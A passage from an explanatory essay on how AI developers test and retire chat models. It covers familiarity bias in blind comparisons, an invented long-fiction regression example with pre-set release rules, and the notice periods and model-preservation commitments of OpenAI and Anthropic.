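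A style setting addresses style preferences that persist when the models' names are hidden. In 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, OpenAI acknowledged that one default couldn't suit everyone's preferences. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes six main styles, including Friendly, Professional and Efficient, and an experiment with separate controls for warmth, length, emojis and how easy answers are to scan. Before relying on such a setting, a developer could give a random half of its established users the new model with its style set to resemble the old one. If the new model's share of preferences in blind comparisons rose from 46% to about 50% with that setting, the setting would be removing most of the difference.

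A warmth control can't reproduce a user's history with a model or that model's particular character. Settings were evidently not enough for some of GPT-4o's defenders, since #keep4o posts peaked three months after OpenAI introduced these options.

Sometimes users miss something the developer removed on purpose. According to Fortune (2026), people who preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 objected partly to guardrails that OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship some of them had formed with the model. A developer that believes such a change protects people shouldn't offer a setting to undo it. It should still record what these users lost and explain the decision, because it would be untrue to tell them that the new model is better in every way.

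### A defect in long fiction

Suppose the developer of the invented successor also finds that it starts to confuse the characters after about 30,000 words of a story. Only 3% of users write fiction that long, but newcomers among them run into the problem too, so it is a real regression. The table shows how many tasks each model completes acceptably, counting every user equally.

| Users (invented figures) | Share of users | Incumbent | Successor |
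|---|---|---|---|
| Writers of long fiction | 3% | 75% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 97% | 75% | 79% |
| All users | 100% | 75% | 77.7% |

The average rises by 2.7 points although the novelists' success rate falls by 40 points. Without the defect, the average would have risen by 4 points, so the defect lowers it by only 1.3. That difference is too small to detect with a test of 1,000 tasks, which has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Blind votes on short answers wouldn't reveal the defect at all, because it appears only once a story is long.

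The developer can release the successor for everything except long fiction, which can stay on the incumbent until engineers fix the defect. Across all users, the gain of 3.9 points (0.97 × 4) is more than three times the loss of 1.2 points (0.03 × 40), and every week of delay withholds the better model from 97% of users. This is a good reason to give those users the successor. It doesn't justify taking the incumbent away from the novelists, because a programmer's four extra good answers in a hundred don't help a novelist whose chapters no longer make sense.

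A rule that let any loss block a release would stop nearly every release, because every upgrade that raised the average score in Xu and Wu's tests also brought some reliable losses. It is more useful to ask how serious the damage is, whether users will notice it in time and whether they have an alternative. The fiction defect is serious and hard to notice in time, since a writer may discover the confusion only after drafting several chapters. If the developer also removes the incumbent, writers lose their alternative.

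A change that suits most users can accidentally harm a minority. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning in two of its settings, Standard and Light, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also unintentionally shortened reasoning in Extended, the setting for people who want the model to reason longer. The company restored it on 4 February. Average satisfaction could have stayed high throughout, because most people may have been happy with the extra speed, so OpenAI would have had to look at Extended separately to notice the problem.

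For the same reason, the developer needs to recruit small groups of users deliberately. If only 3% of users write long fiction, a random sample would need about 16,700 people to include 500 of them. The developer would do better to invite writers directly and test the models on whole manuscripts.

### What to decide before seeing the results

Before the tests begin, a developer should write down its main measure, the subgroups it will examine, how long it will wait and which results would stop the release. If it sets these rules after seeing the results, it can describe the same 52% as a win, a tie or a reason for caution. The table applies one possible set of rules to the invented release.

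| Decision | Rule set in advance (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | New users' blind votes, weighted to established users' tasks; the lower end of the range must be above 47% | Pass: the range starts at 48.6% |
| Subgroups | The successor must not be clearly worse at programming, translation, personal talk or long fiction | Fail: personal talk and long fiction |
| Waiting period | Eight weeks, with a random group keeping the incumbent | Completed |
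| Departures | No more than 5 points above the group keeping the incumbent | Fail: 10 points above |

The 47% threshold means the developer will accept a successor that might be slightly less popular than the incumbent, but not one that might be more than 3 points below an even split. That is reasonable if the successor has other advantages. If popularity is the only reason for the change, the developer should require the lower end to be above 50%, and the invented successor would fail. Either rule is defensible if the developer chooses it before the votes come in.

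New users' votes don't show whether the switch will drive established users away, so departures need a separate limit. In the invented release, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If departures exceed the limit, the developer shouldn't force established users to switch, but new customers can still start with the successor.

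Naming the subgroups early also reduces false alarms. If the two models are equally good and the developer checks 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With four subgroups it is 19%. If the new model does badly in an unexpected subgroup, the developer should test that subgroup again with new people or prompts before blocking the release or dismissing the result.

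OpenAI has promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative, but the promise doesn't specify how strong a tester's doubts must be. A developer can make such a rule more useful by asking expert testers to record their verdicts before they see the A/B results, and by naming someone outside the launch team who must answer any objection in writing. Otherwise, favourable A/B results will usually outweigh a tester's vague feeling that the model is "slightly off".

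### If there is money for only two tests

A small team should run a defect check on saved requests and a blind comparison with people who have never used the old model. The defect check needs no participants and finds faults that engineers can fix. The blind comparison shows whether the new model is noticeably worse for people who aren't used to the old one, which is the main thing the team needs to know before deciding whether to revert.

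With little extra work, the team can extend the defect check by running each old prompt twice on both models, once with the user's custom instructions and once without them. It should also deliberately include a few long jobs. If 3% of requests are for long fiction, a random sample of 200 will contain about six, and perhaps none will be long enough to expose the fault.

With 300 votes, the blind comparison has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so it can rule out a very large loss but can't identify a narrow winner. The voters should try the same tasks as established users, in roughly the same proportions. In the invented release, the two tests would probably have exposed the fiction defect and shown no large overall loss among newcomers. The team could then have fixed the defect and released the successor while keeping the incumbent available, much as a larger company would after running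 every test.

The team gives up knowing how much of the 13-point gap between 52% and 39% came from the names and how much from habit. It might therefore waste effort on a style setting when a better announcement would have helped more. It would also have no early warning of users leaving. Keeping the incumbent available partly makes up for this, because unhappy users can go back to it instead of cancelling.

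The team already hears from established users through complaints, cancellations and usage figures, but it has no such feedback from people without a history with the incumbent. That is a reason to test the second group, even though established users are the ones paying.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about notice periods than about tests for familiarity bias. The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes, announcements and API policy, and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

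| Model and service | Notice | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | Three months | 13 February 2026 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 15 days | 13 February 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 30 days | 27 June 2026 |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 90 days | 26 August 2026 |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's API | Six months | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's API | Three months | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's API | 60 days | 22 January 2027 |

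When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept GPT-5 available to paying users for three months so that they could "compare and adapt at their own pace". It also promised plenty of notice before future retirements. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026 and again gave paying users three months with an older model, GPT-5.3.

GPT-4o's users got much less warning. According to Nairametrics (2026), Altman had assured them of ample notice when OpenAI restored the model in August 2025, but the company announced the retirement only 15 days ahead. Users did have almost six months before the announcement to try newer models, but they couldn't plan the switch because they didn't know when their access would end. Fifteen days is too short even for most daily users to adjust. By the rough estimate given earlier, occasional users may need eight to twelve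 weeks, which three months' notice would cover.

OpenAI gave some customers more time with older models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also describes a switch that lets administrators restore some older models for a limited time. For everyone else, old conversations moved to newer models automatically. This keeps old chats working, but a user can reopen a familiar conversation and get replies from a model they aren't used to.

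OpenAI commits in writing to giving developers who use its API at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. GPT-5 got exactly six months' notice, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, and OpenAI gives no reason on its page. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The complaint seems justified unless one of the exceptions applies.

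Access through the API also didn't preserve the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version it updated to match the one in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. As Wu points out, the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024. Someone who moved to the API to keep a familiar model would have found an older one, and could have mistaken the difference for a fault in their own prompts.

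Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and the five rounds of retirements it announced between February and November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. An eight-week trial takes 56 days, so a customer who waits for the announcement to start one has only a few days left to act on the results. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date of each model, which lets customers schedule tests long before any announcement. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026 and will not be retired before 22 September 2027.

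Both companies give customers sensible but general advice on testing. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, written for people attached to a particular model, suggests that they compare models on the conversations that matter most to them, turn on memory, and ask Claude to draft instructions from past chats they liked. These steps could ease the transition, but Anthropic reports no measurements and concedes that their effect is limited. A side-by-side comparison in the app shows the models' names, so a user who wants to exclude the label effect has to ask someone else to hide them.

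Permanent access is rarer. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so Anthropic could bring an old one back, but users can't use it in the meantime. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* goes further for that popular model, keeping it available to all paying Claude users after its retirement in January 2026. Anthropic doesn't promise this for other models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. For most developers, it is therefore more realistic to commit to access for a stated period than to indefinite access.

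Neither company describes a test that would separate familiarity bias from a model's own faults. OpenAI's 2025 account of its review process lists offline evaluations, expert spot checks, safety tests and small A/B tests, but doesn't mention analysing new users separately or keeping a random group on the old model for weeks. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model before launch. These volunteers may find faults that automated tests miss, but they are likely to enjoy trying new models, so their ratings could be higher than those of users who later have to switch.
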